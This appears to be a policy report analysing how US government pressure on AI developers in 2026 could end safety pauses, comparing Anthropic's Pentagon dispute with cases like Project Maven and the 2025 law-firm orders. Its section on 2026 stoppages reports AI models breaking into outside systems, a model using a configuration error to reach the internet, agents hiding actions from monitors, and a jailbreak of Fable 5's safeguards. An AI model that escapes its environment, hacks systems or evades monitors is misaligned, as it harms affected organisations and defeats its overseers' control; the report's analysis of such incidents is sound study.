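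Google must change any filter that blocks a lawful request from the department, and this duty matters more than its agreement's weak language on surveillance. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps "full discretion" over its filters. Google's later agreement thus gave the department more than OpenAI's had, although OpenAI had hoped its own terms would become the standard.

On May 1 the Department of War announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks. It named seven that morning and added Oracle hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, describes the permitted use only as "lawful operational use".

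| Company | Date in 2026 | What is public about usage limits |
|---|---|---|
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | February 23 and May 1 | All lawful uses; no contract text |
| OpenAI | February 27, amended by March 2; May 1 | All lawful purposes, with written limits on surveillance and weapons; OpenAI controls its filters |
| Google | April 28 and May 1 | Any lawful purpose; reported limits that experts consider unenforceable; Google adjusts filters on request |
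| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Reflection | May 1 | "Lawful operational use"; no contract text |
| Oracle | May 1 | "Lawful use", in a press release from Oracle (2026) |

Many people who build these models disagreed with their employers' choices, or at least with how the government treated Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic on March 13, "in Their Personal Capacities", according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. OpenAI had signed with the Pentagon two weeks earlier, and Google signed about six weeks later. The brief may have helped Anthropic in court, but it did not stop Google from accepting the Pentagon's terms.

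### When rivals accept the terms

Each agreement with a rival made Anthropic easier to replace. Before the dispute, Claude was the only model from the department's generative AI platform that was also part of its classified work, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). xAI's agreement to supply classified systems became public on February 23, the day before Hegseth told Amodei that the department had "many other vendors". Having a substitute made Hegseth's threat more believable, though the timing does not prove that he waited for one before making the threat.

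Michael gave CNBC much the same explanation for the May agreements, saying that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and that the department had learned its one partner "didn't really want to work with us in the way we wanted". There are also ordinary reasons to want several suppliers. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the move was "long overdue", partly because users can compare the models' answers.

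A refusal is also less useful if a rival agrees to do the work. Suppose Anthropic refuses to let Claude help a drone choose targets because Claude makes too many mistakes. If another company supplies an equally unreliable model the next week, the drone is just as dangerous as it would have been with Claude. Anthropic has kept its own model out of the drone, which may matter a great deal to its staff, but it has prevented little harm.

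Rivals' willingness to do the disputed work can reverse a firm's decision. In the earlier example, a firm valued refusing at $1.5 billion, and the threat to drive away its contractors and customers had an expected cost of $1.3 billion when a court acted within a month, so the firm would refuse. Suppose that $1 billion of the value of refusing is the harm the firm expects to prevent, and the rest is staff loyalty and bargaining power. If rivals then sign and would do four fifths of the work anyway, refusing prevents only $200 million of harm and is worth $700 million in total, so the firm would give way.

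The last company still refusing stands out, which partly offsets the pressure to give way. Anthropic gained attention from customers and engineers that it would not have gained if every other developer had refused too.

Once the government has other suppliers, it loses less by punishing the one that refuses, but it also has less need to do so because it can already get the work done. Officials may still want the last holdout to agree. Warren cited a New York Times report that some officials hoped the new deals would "push Anthropic to drop its reservations", and accused the department of using its talks with other suppliers to pressure the company.

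Developers could stop the government from playing them off against each other by jointly refusing a contract term, but antitrust law makes this risky. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), private lawyers in Washington had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held that this was an illegal boycott, even though the buyer was a government and the lawyers said they had a political purpose. AI developers could argue that they were protecting the public rather than their prices. A cautious company would still hesitate to sign such a pact, and could more safely publish its own limits and hope others did the same.

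Google's position shows how each company that accepts these terms makes it easier for the next to do the same. Nolan notes that Google can tell its employees it is hardly the only company to accept them, and that refusing could bring serious legal and business risks. In February, OpenAI could point only to xAI as another company that had accepted.

### Agencies still wanted Mythos

Switching to rivals works only if their products are good enough, and in April agencies wanted Anthropic's Mythos despite the dispute. The Energy Department and the Treasury were among those seeking access, to look for flaws in the electric grid and the financial system, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The Pentagon called Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned it*, which summarizes reporting by Axios. One official said every agency except the Department of War wanted to use Anthropic.

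Even the department was divided, since its own NSA was already using the model, according to two unnamed sources in Axios's *Scoop* (2026). The Decoder's *White House moves to restore Anthropic access after Pentagon standoff* reports that later in April the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies work with the company again. One source quoted there described this as a way to "save face and bring em back in".

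The pressure continued despite the demand for Mythos. On June 10, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the White House had remained silent while agencies clamored for new AI tools. Two weeks later, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). The headline links the loss to the designation, but the loss also fell within the 18 days when an export order restricted the model.

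Being ahead in cybersecurity gave Anthropic an advantage over other suppliers, but it did not persuade Hegseth to withdraw the designation.

### Google leaves Project Maven, 2018

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone surveillance footage. Google's own staff pressed it to quit. Thousands signed a petition, and several resigned. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. It then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, and a few months later withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion.

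The government had little leverage over Google. The company reportedly stood to earn about $9 million from the first contract, less than 0.01% of its annual revenue. Military leaders criticized the decision, but no official labeled Google a security risk or told its customers to leave.

Google's departure from Project Maven kept its own technology out of drone targeting and delayed the Pentagon somewhat, but it did not stop the project. Other companies, including Palantir, took over the work, and by early 2026 the Maven Smart System was using Claude.

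Eight years later, protests by Google's staff failed, even though the letter against the 2026 agreement grew to about a thousand signatures. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists staff once used to organize. Google had removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public website in February 2025, a year before the Anthropic dispute, so pressure from Hegseth cannot explain the whole change.

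Google has still turned down some military work. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. A company can quietly decline one project and still accept a broad contract term, and officials may find a quiet refusal much easier to tolerate than a public one.

### Qwest and the NSA, 2001

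Joseph Nacchio, the former chief executive of the telephone company Qwest, claimed the NSA asked for Qwest's help at a meeting in February 2001. He said he refused because he thought the request was illegal, and that the agency then denied Qwest contracts the company had expected to win. If his account is true, the government used contracts to punish a refusal. The claim became public in October 2007, when a court released censored documents from his criminal case.

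A jury had convicted Nacchio of insider trading six months earlier, for selling shares while he knew that Qwest was in trouble. His account supported his defense, because expecting large secret contracts would have given him a reason to be optimistic, but the jury never heard it. Much of the evidence remained classified, so outsiders cannot check what the NSA asked for or why it chose other contractors.

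Qwest was also a weak candidate for new business. It later removed more than $2 billion from the revenue it had reported for 2000 and 2001. An agency could have had doubts about such a supplier without wanting to punish it.

The claim that Qwest refused is more credible than the claim that the government retaliated. Nacchio's lawyer said in 2006 that Qwest had also declined to hand over customers' call records after the September 2001 attacks because the government offered no court order, and newspaper reports supported him. Qwest does not seem to have been permanently excluded from federal work, since it won a place on a major federal telecommunications contract in 2007, under new management.

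### Amazon drops WikiLeaks, 2010

In late November 2010, WikiLeaks began publishing secret American diplomatic cables and moved its website to servers it rented from Amazon. On November 30, staff of the Senate homeland security committee, chaired by Joe Lieberman, asked Amazon about this. Amazon removed the site the next day. Lieberman praised the decision and called on other companies to stop hosting WikiLeaks.

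Neither Lieberman nor his staff had the power to order a website offline. Amazon denied that the inquiry had caused its decision and said that WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service by publishing material that it did not own and that might endanger people. Those terms did exist, but Amazon enforced them a day after the call, which probably affected at least the timing.

WikiLeaks found hosts in Europe, and supporters copied the site to hundreds of other addresses, so the cables stayed online. Within a week PayPal, Visa and MasterCard had also stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks. This did more lasting damage because few other companies could replace them.

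Amazon had little reason to resist, since WikiLeaks was a small, controversial customer. Anthropic, by contrast, was one of the cloud companies' largest customers when Hegseth announced his boycott in 2026. A single phone call might work against the host of a small developer but fail against the host of a large one.

### The law firms, 2025

In early 2025 President Trump issued executive orders against five large law firms, mostly because of their clients, their past cases or lawyers they had employed. The orders restricted the firms' access to federal buildings and suspended their lawyers' security clearances. They also told agencies to make federal contractors disclose any business with the firms, which gave clients with federal contracts a reason to leave. A year later, Hegseth's contractor boycott threatened Anthropic in much the same way.

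Paul Weiss, one of the five, settled six days after the order against it by promising $40 million of free legal work on causes that both it and the administration supported. Eight other firms settled before Trump had issued any order against them. Together, the nine firms promised $940 million of free legal work.

The other four, Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey, sued. Within a week of suing, each won a temporary court order blocking much of the executive order against it. In May and June 2025, four trial judges struck down the executive orders as unconstitutional, and the government appealed.

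When Paul Weiss settled, it had good reason to expect a similar result, because a judge had already blocked much of the order against Perkins Coie. But its chairman, Brad Karp, told colleagues that winning would not have solved the main problem, which was that clients would see the firm as out of favor with the administration. He also said other firms were trying to recruit its lawyers and take its clients.

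Perkins Coie faced the same danger but fought it in court. It told the court that its fifteen largest clients, which brought in nearly a quarter of its revenue, all had or wanted government contracts. The kind of work firms do may partly explain why they responded differently. A firm that mainly handles mergers needs officials to approve its clients' deals, while a firm that mainly handles lawsuits would damage its reputation by giving up its own case.

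The law firms that settled still faced uncertainty. Trump soon suggested putting their promised free work to other uses, including trade negotiations, and several prominent partners left Paul Weiss to start their own firm. A developer that gives up a restriction to end a dispute could likewise face another demand later and lose employees who had wanted it to hold out.

### Didi in China, 2021

Chinese regulators reportedly suggested in 2021 that the ride-hailing company Didi delay selling its shares in New York until it had checked the security of its data. They gave no formal order. Didi went ahead on June 30 and raised $4.4 billion.

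Two days later China's internet regulator opened a security review and stopped Didi from registering new users. It then ordered app stores to remove the company's app. In 2022 Didi withdrew its shares from the New York Stock Exchange and accepted a fine of about $1.2 billion. Its app did not return to Chinese stores until January 2023.

Didi did not publicly contest these measures in court. It earned nearly all its revenue in China, where the same government could restrict its app, its data and its drivers. A company in that position has to treat a government suggestion almost as an order, because no judge is likely to suspend the punishment for ignoring it. Anthropic obtained an injunction against the broadest measures it faced after 27 days, while Didi's app stayed out of app stores for about a year and a half.

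### What separated those who refused

| Firm | Response | Revenue exposed | Rivals ready to step in | Courts | Public or staff support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Refused | Under 1% directly; billions feared through other customers | For most work, but not at first for Mythos | Sued; won one case and lost the other | Strong among AI staff at rival firms |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Accepted, with written limits | Not public | xAI | Not used | Backlash against accepting |
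| Google, 2026 | Accepted | Not public | xAI and OpenAI | Not used | Staff protest against accepting |
| Google, 2018 | Left Project Maven | Under 0.01% in the first contract | Yes | Not needed | Thousands of staff in favor of leaving |
| Qwest, 2001 | Refused, by Nacchio's account | Contracts it hoped to win | Yes | No known suit over the contracts | None, because the request was secret |
| Amazon, 2010 | Dropped WikiLeaks | No known threat | Other hosts | Not used | Divided |
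| Nine law firms, 2025 | Settled | Potentially large, through clients | Yes | Available but not used | Criticism of the settlements |
| Four law firms, 2025 | Sued | Potentially large, through clients | Yes | Won at trial level | Briefs from hundreds of other firms |
| Didi, 2021 | Ignored the suggestion, then complied | Nearly all | Yes | Little prospect of relief | Little that could help it |

Direct revenue does not explain these firms' decisions well. Google in 2018 and Anthropic could easily afford to lose their military contracts, but presumably so could Google in 2026. The law firms that gave way and those that resisted all stood to lose important clients. Firms' decisions seem to depend more on whether those clients would wait for a court to rule and whether the firm's own people would forgive it for giving way.

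Having rivals also does not distinguish the firms that gave way from those that did not, since nearly every firm had competitors that could replace it. Competition mostly affected what a refusal achieved. Maven continued without Google, and WikiLeaks stayed online without Amazon.

Access to courts seems almost necessary for a firm to hold out against a determined government, but it is not sufficient. The nine law firms that settled could have used the same courts as the four that won. Google signed its agreement a month after Judge Lin had suspended the broadest measures against Anthropic.

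A recent court ruling may also make developers less likely to refuse contract terms. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit majority wrote that the president and the secretary of war "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". Michael celebrated the ruling by writing that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command", according to MeriTalk. A developer deciding whether to refuse a contract term now has to consider that it could receive a designation that survives in court. When OpenAI and Google signed, they did not know that the courts would uphold one.

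Public support helped most when it came from people the company could not easily replace. Google's engineers were hard to replace in 2018 but much less so in 2026. OpenAI's customers and staff could not stop its agreement, but they probably helped improve it.

These cases are few, and they differ in country, industry and kind of demand. They also all became public, which makes refusals look more common than they are, since a company has to file a complaint in court to sue but can quietly agree to an official's request without announcing it. Qwest's story came out only because prosecutors charged its chief executive with a crime. Google's agreement was leaked to the press, and a researcher at its DeepMind unit told Nolan that many staff still didn't know about it. Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements by July 20, and for the names of any other companies whose talks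 with the department had failed.

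## Could this pressure end a safety pause without a seizure?

Anthropic only had to sign a contract to satisfy Hegseth in February 2026. Claude already ran on the department's systems, and the contract would have permitted officers to use it in two more ways. A developer has to do much more to end a safety pause. If it has stopped training a model, its engineers have to restart the training, monitor it and fix problems, perhaps for months. Excluding the developer from contracts does not make anyone do this work, and it stops the government from buying the resulting model.

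Government leverage can therefore end a pause only if the developer changes its mind or says it has. Ending a pause on releasing a finished model takes far fewer willing people than ending a pause on training. A small team can put a finished model on sale, but a training run needs many specialists, who could easily find jobs at rival companies.

### What developers stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted work on safety grounds in 2026, mostly after their models had broken into other organizations' computers. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, an AI startup. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on August 18, the company then stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, and checked each kind of work before letting it resume.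 It also paused reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI also worried that Astra, its next model, might be capable of critically dangerous cyberattacks. On August 7 it slowed Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its own safety framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It began releasing the model on September 3, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

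In September, OpenAI again suspended training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It set teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training and internal use of the models on October 1. During the pause, it also halted the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

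Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company was still arguing that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) revealed that the company had paused some of its own training for several weeks. The two positions are compatible because Anthropic had halted only its riskier training environments (the simulated tasks a model practices on). But because Anthropic did not disclose the pause sooner, officials may not know about a pause in training until it is nearly over.

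On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next model at least six weeks late. He said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The delay is therefore closer to a precaution than to a pause based on evidence that a particular model is unsafe.

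| Developer | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) |
| OpenAI, August | Some work on Astra, and its release | 27 days until the release began |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside and internal cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Internal tests stopped briefly; both kinds had resumed by August 31 |
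| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks; some were still paused on August 31 |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, past the October date OpenAI had planned |
| Anthropic, November | Training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

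No known report describes a government pressing OpenAI or Anthropic to resume any of this work. Neither company mentions such pressure in its posts, although officials could have applied it privately.

In the documented cases, officials played a minor role or favored caution. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the Astra delay. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported one of the incidents that led Anthropic to tighten its testing. After OpenAI resumed most of its work, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman "with serious alarm" about reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of its failures (Blumenthal, 2026).

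The government apparently tolerated these stoppages, but it might not accept a long one. The completed pauses lasted weeks, the companies kept selling their existing models, and the Department of War had several other suppliers. Neither company chose to withdraw a model that customers were already using, which would have been much more provocative.

### Why Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from its customers in June, three days after launching it, because of the Commerce Department's export order. Anthropic also switched the model off for Americans, which the order did not require.

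Amazon's researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", and that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic answered in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique exposed no such abilities. It said that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

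Both sides had motives for describing the danger as they did, and Anthropic ran the tests itself. But it named the models it compared, so others could check its claim if they had Amazon's report.

The government lifted the controls in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 remained restricted until June 30. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, quick reports of serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for government testing.

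This suspension was legally compelled, so it is weak evidence about whether threats can end a developer's voluntary pause. It is an example of officials and a developer ending a stoppage by agreeing on a technical fix, despite disagreeing about how serious the original problem was.

### Giving in to threatened losses

The simplest way for government leverage to end a pause is to make the developer decide that the pause costs too much. A pause is expensive even without government threats. OpenAI wrote that its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that its new monitoring system used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as what it monitored. Anthropic's two limits on military use, by contrast, cost it little until the government retaliated.

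Suppose a developer is willing to lose a total of $1.5 billion on a pause that costs $200 million a month in delayed sales and idle computers. It can plan to pause for seven and a half months. If the government's threats add an expected loss of $900 million, the remaining $600 million covers three months. In this invented example, the threats shorten the pause by more than half but do not prevent it.

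A developer with strong evidence that its model is dangerous will resist this pressure harder. If it restarts a model that it believes will break into hospital computers, and the model does so, the developer may face lawsuits and lose customers, and officials will probably not share the blame. The government could offer to cover some of the legal claims, as US law already allows for certain unusually hazardous defense contracts, but it could not restore the developer's reputation.

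Officials may also hesitate to carry out their threats. In mid-July the Air Force told major contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by September 1 or risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month it told them to disregard the instruction for now, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Senior NSA officials had argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. A developer that pauses a dangerous model has some protection if it still supplies another model that the NSA needs, but not if the agency depends on the paused one.

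### Investors, directors and cloud partners

Officials can also try to persuade the people a developer depends on. Anthropic gained many new shareholders when it went public on November 19, raising $81 billion. The next day Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk to the Department of War, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Before trading opened that morning, the shares were about 10 percent below the previous day's close.

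Michael probably did not cause much of this fall. According to Freedom Bunker, a weak source, the shares were already sliding when he spoke, and AI stocks in general were also falling. Steve Bannon, a former White House strategist, complained that the timing was bad, which does not suggest a coordinated attempt to hurt the company. But an official who did want to frighten shareholders could try to do so in a television interview, without using any legal power.

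Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after the share sale. By then its market value had fallen from $2 trillion on the first day of trading to about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei acknowledged "costly delays" and went ahead anyway. This is decent evidence that falling shares do not automatically end a precaution, but a six-week delay is a small sacrifice for shareholders, and a pause with no end date would be harder to defend.

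Anthropic's founders also have enough votes to ignore most shareholders. At a developer without such an arrangement, investors could replace the directors, and the directors could replace the chief executive who ordered the pause. This takes time, so it threatens a year-long pause more than a month-long one.

A cloud partner could apply pressure faster, without cutting off any computers, by insisting on full payment while the machines sit idle. A developer that has stopped training for safety reasons still owes what it promised to pay, and it might need the cloud company's permission to defer the bills. Officials who wanted the pause to end could ask the cloud company to refuse. They could also try to persuade its technical staff to oppose the pause. Amazon's researchers supplied evidence that led the government to restrict Fable 5, and a partner's researchers could also conclude that a paused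 model is safe enough.

### Helping a rival until the pause seems pointless

A government can weaken a developer's reason for pausing without threatening the developer. Anthropic once pledged to pause training if its models' capabilities surpassed its ability to make them safe, as Axios noted when OpenAI delayed Astra. The pledge was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to the dangers of its models. Anthropic dropped the pledge in the version that took effect on February 24, 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

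Hegseth also gave his ultimatum on February 24, but the company must have begun rewriting the policy well before that meeting. Semafor reports that the company changed the policy to avoid slowing development. A rival's progress was therefore enough to weaken the commitment without a government order.

Under such a policy, a government that speeds up the competitor can remove the developer's obligation to pause. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that leading US developers are often only a few months apart. If a developer is three months ahead, a six-week pause uses up about half of its lead. The government could eliminate the rest by giving the competitor contracts and computing power.

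Officials could also help a rival by permitting it to release a model. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Both companies wanted a standard review process instead of case-by-case decisions (Axios, 2026, *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon*). If officials approved one company's model in a week and another's in two months, the first company would gain an advantage without receiving a contract. There is no public evidence that officials have done this to end a pause.

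A pause can still reduce some risks when a rival keeps making progress. One company's restraint prevents little when customers can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But if the danger is that a model escapes during its own training, stopping the training prevents that escape, even if a rival has an equally dangerous model.

Amodei's November delay also suggests that a company may wait even when it has no firm duty to. Still, his essay contains the argument a government would use against a longer pause. He called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Mathur puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so officials could accept a short delay but object strongly to a six-month one.

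### Resuming under agreed safeguards

In the stoppages that ended in 2026, each developer largely decided for itself what it had to fix, and resumed when it decided its new safeguards were good enough. OpenAI separated risky work from the internet and expanded its monitoring. Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment and alerts a person.

A government that wants a pause to end can try to lower the standard for ending it. Suppose a developer stops training until it understands why its model deceives testers. Officials offer a secure data center, government testers and quick approval to sell the model if the developer will instead settle for a monitor that catches most of the deception. The developer can accept in good faith and announce that the pause worked. Perhaps it did, but nobody has yet explained why the model deceives testers.

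Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the developer had solved the safety problem or only found an acceptable reason to end the pause. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Journalists and the public, who lack the reviewers' expertise and access, would have little chance of confirming such fixes themselves.

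A developer can make itself harder to persuade to end a pause by publishing its conditions for resuming before anyone presses it. During a security effort that began in April, Anthropic set "strict exit criteria" that each reassigned team had to meet before returning to its usual work. Publishing such criteria would let others notice if the developer dropped one after a meeting at the White House.

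This seems the most likely of the four ways leverage could work, because both sides can claim success, the developer keeps its staff, and the government gets its model without having to defend anything in court.

### Which pauses are most exposed

The table gives a judgment for each combination, assuming that the evidence of danger is serious but disputed and that the government wants the work to resume.

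| What the developer has stopped | It yields to threatened losses | Investors, directors or partners make it yield | A rival makes the pause seem pointless | It resumes under agreed safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Possible over several months; officials want a product that does not exist yet | Possible; payments for idle computers add up | Likely if the lead is small, because the developer falls behind every month | Likely; it can restart with smaller runs and more monitoring |
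| Releasing a finished model | Likely; officials know what they are missing and release takes little work | Possible; owners can see an unsold product | Likely if a rival sells something similar; weaker if the model itself may escape control | Very likely; it can begin with a few approved customers |
| Hosting a model in use | Likely; customers leave at once and the developer may be in breach | Likely; partners that resell the model lose income immediately | Possible, but a good substitute also makes the government less eager to get the model back | Very likely; it can restore the service with new filters |
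| Using a model internally | Unlikely; officials may not know and lose nothing at first | Unlikely unless other work falls badly behind | Possible if rivals use their own models to work faster | Likely; staff can resume with tighter monitoring |

Government pressure can most easily end a pause when the developer has withdrawn a service already in use. The government can make threats quickly, the loss affects many people, and a small engineering team can switch the model back on. The developer may also have weaker legal defenses, because the government could call the withdrawal a breach of contract or try to label the company a supply-chain risk.

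A training halt is harder to end with threats but more vulnerable to competition. Officials could cancel every contract and still have no new model, but if a rival overtakes the developer, the developer's managers may decide that waiting no longer helps. Restrictions on internal use are the safest from government pressure, mostly because outsiders can't see them. Scripps News reports that Anthropic waits 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, a delay that would be hard for an official to object to or even check.

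The strength of the evidence matters more than any of these differences. A developer convinced that a model could kill thousands of people would probably refuse to end the pause under almost any pressure, and a government that believed the same evidence would want it to refuse. Pressure is most likely to succeed when test results are mixed, because managers afraid of losing customers can then persuade themselves that the model is safe.

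### How long the pressure and the pause last

The formal notices of Anthropic's designation came eight days after Hegseth's ultimatum. OpenAI's pauses of 11 days and two weeks would have been long enough for him to punish the company, but he would have had little reason to, because OpenAI would have resumed training before contractors had replaced its models.

Judge Lin's first injunction came 27 days after the posts by Trump and Hegseth. At that speed, a two-week pause would end before a judge intervened, and a six-week delay like Anthropic's would have about two weeks left when the injunction arrived.

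A developer planning a pause of half a year or longer has to assume that it may be excluded from defense work for the whole period, even if it believes it will eventually win in court. The Section 4713 designation took effect in March and was still in place when Michael gave his interview in November. The developer might not get an early injunction, because Lin's decision depended heavily on Anthropic's public speech, and a silent pause is probably not speech.

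Courts are most likely to suspend officials' most damaging threats. A government that wants to end a long pause through gradual pressure may do better with a narrow exclusion that survives in court and steady help for a competitor.

### Would the staff do the work?

Engineers who believe a model is dangerous may resign if their company gives in. OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra partly because its own researchers objected, and many Anthropic employees signed a letter calling for companies to coordinate the pace of development. Few people are expert in training the largest models, and losing a few dozen of them could delay a training run for longer than the original pause.

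Others may stay but comply only in form, for example by adding another week of tests or setting a monitor to stop the run at the slightest irregularity. A government official would struggle to distinguish this from ordinary caution, and would be in a weak position to object after a summer in which AI models hacked companies.

But staff are a less reliable obstacle than this suggests, because they disagree among themselves and a developer can give the work to people who always thought the pause was excessive. Protests did not stop OpenAI or Google from signing their Pentagon agreements in 2026. Managers can also see when a team is working unusually slowly, even if officials cannot. Staff resistance is likely to matter most for a new training run, which takes months of skilled work, and least for a finished model, which a few willing engineers can release.

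### A government that wants the pause

Leverage might also fail to end a pause because officials may change their minds when they see the evidence. In the best-documented cases of 2026, the US government wanted AI companies to do less. It restricted Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. In July, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

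The government has also used its position as a customer and regulator to get safety commitments. Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on September 29, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Officials and the companies met again on December 3 and agreed on deadlines. The companies are to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, to monitor model safety, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They must also announce how they will keep models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways.

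The accord does not legally oblige the companies to do any of this. It is still reasonable to call it leverage, because the companies that signed had a lot to lose by offending the administration. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August technology companies were already proposing safety measures to keep getting federal contracts. There is no public record of what would have happened to a company that declined to sign.

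An outside auditor could strengthen or undermine a pause. Officials will find it awkward to demand a model's release if the auditor confirms that the model hides its actions. But if the auditor finds that the company meets the minimum standards, officials can ask why it is still holding the model back. The result depends on whether the standards cover the danger that caused the pause.

Officials may also support a pause for the public while wanting the model for themselves. In June the government let selected organizations use Mythos 5 before it let the public return to Fable 5, although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. This order makes sense when the main danger is criminal misuse, since approved defenders are less likely to misuse a model, but it makes much less sense when the model itself ignores instructions. A developer that paused for that reason could still face pressure to end its pause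 for one defense agency, where a mistake might do the most harm.

### Pausing together

If the leading developers all stopped at once, a government could no longer tell one of them that its rivals were pulling ahead. Anthropic wants the industry to adopt "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". Axios reported that all the frontier companies had joined a letter on pacing by August, but none was stopping altogether. They had agreed on a general aim but could still disagree about when one of them should halt a particular run.

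A joint pause would protect each company from falling behind the others, a pressure Anthropic acknowledged when it changed its own policy. But the pause would be fragile, because the government could offer a large contract to the first company to resume, which would give the others less reason to wait. The companies would also need a way to verify that nobody was training in secret. Antitrust law makes a private agreement risky, so they would probably want the government's approval, which a government opposed to the pause could withhold.

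Developers in China or elsewhere might not join a pause. Amodei has proposed laws that would let regulators block training when safety falls behind. Such a law would solve the antitrust problem within the United States, but it would also make officials responsible for deciding when training could restart. A later administration that wanted faster progress could then change the standard for every company at once.

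### Threats backed by the law

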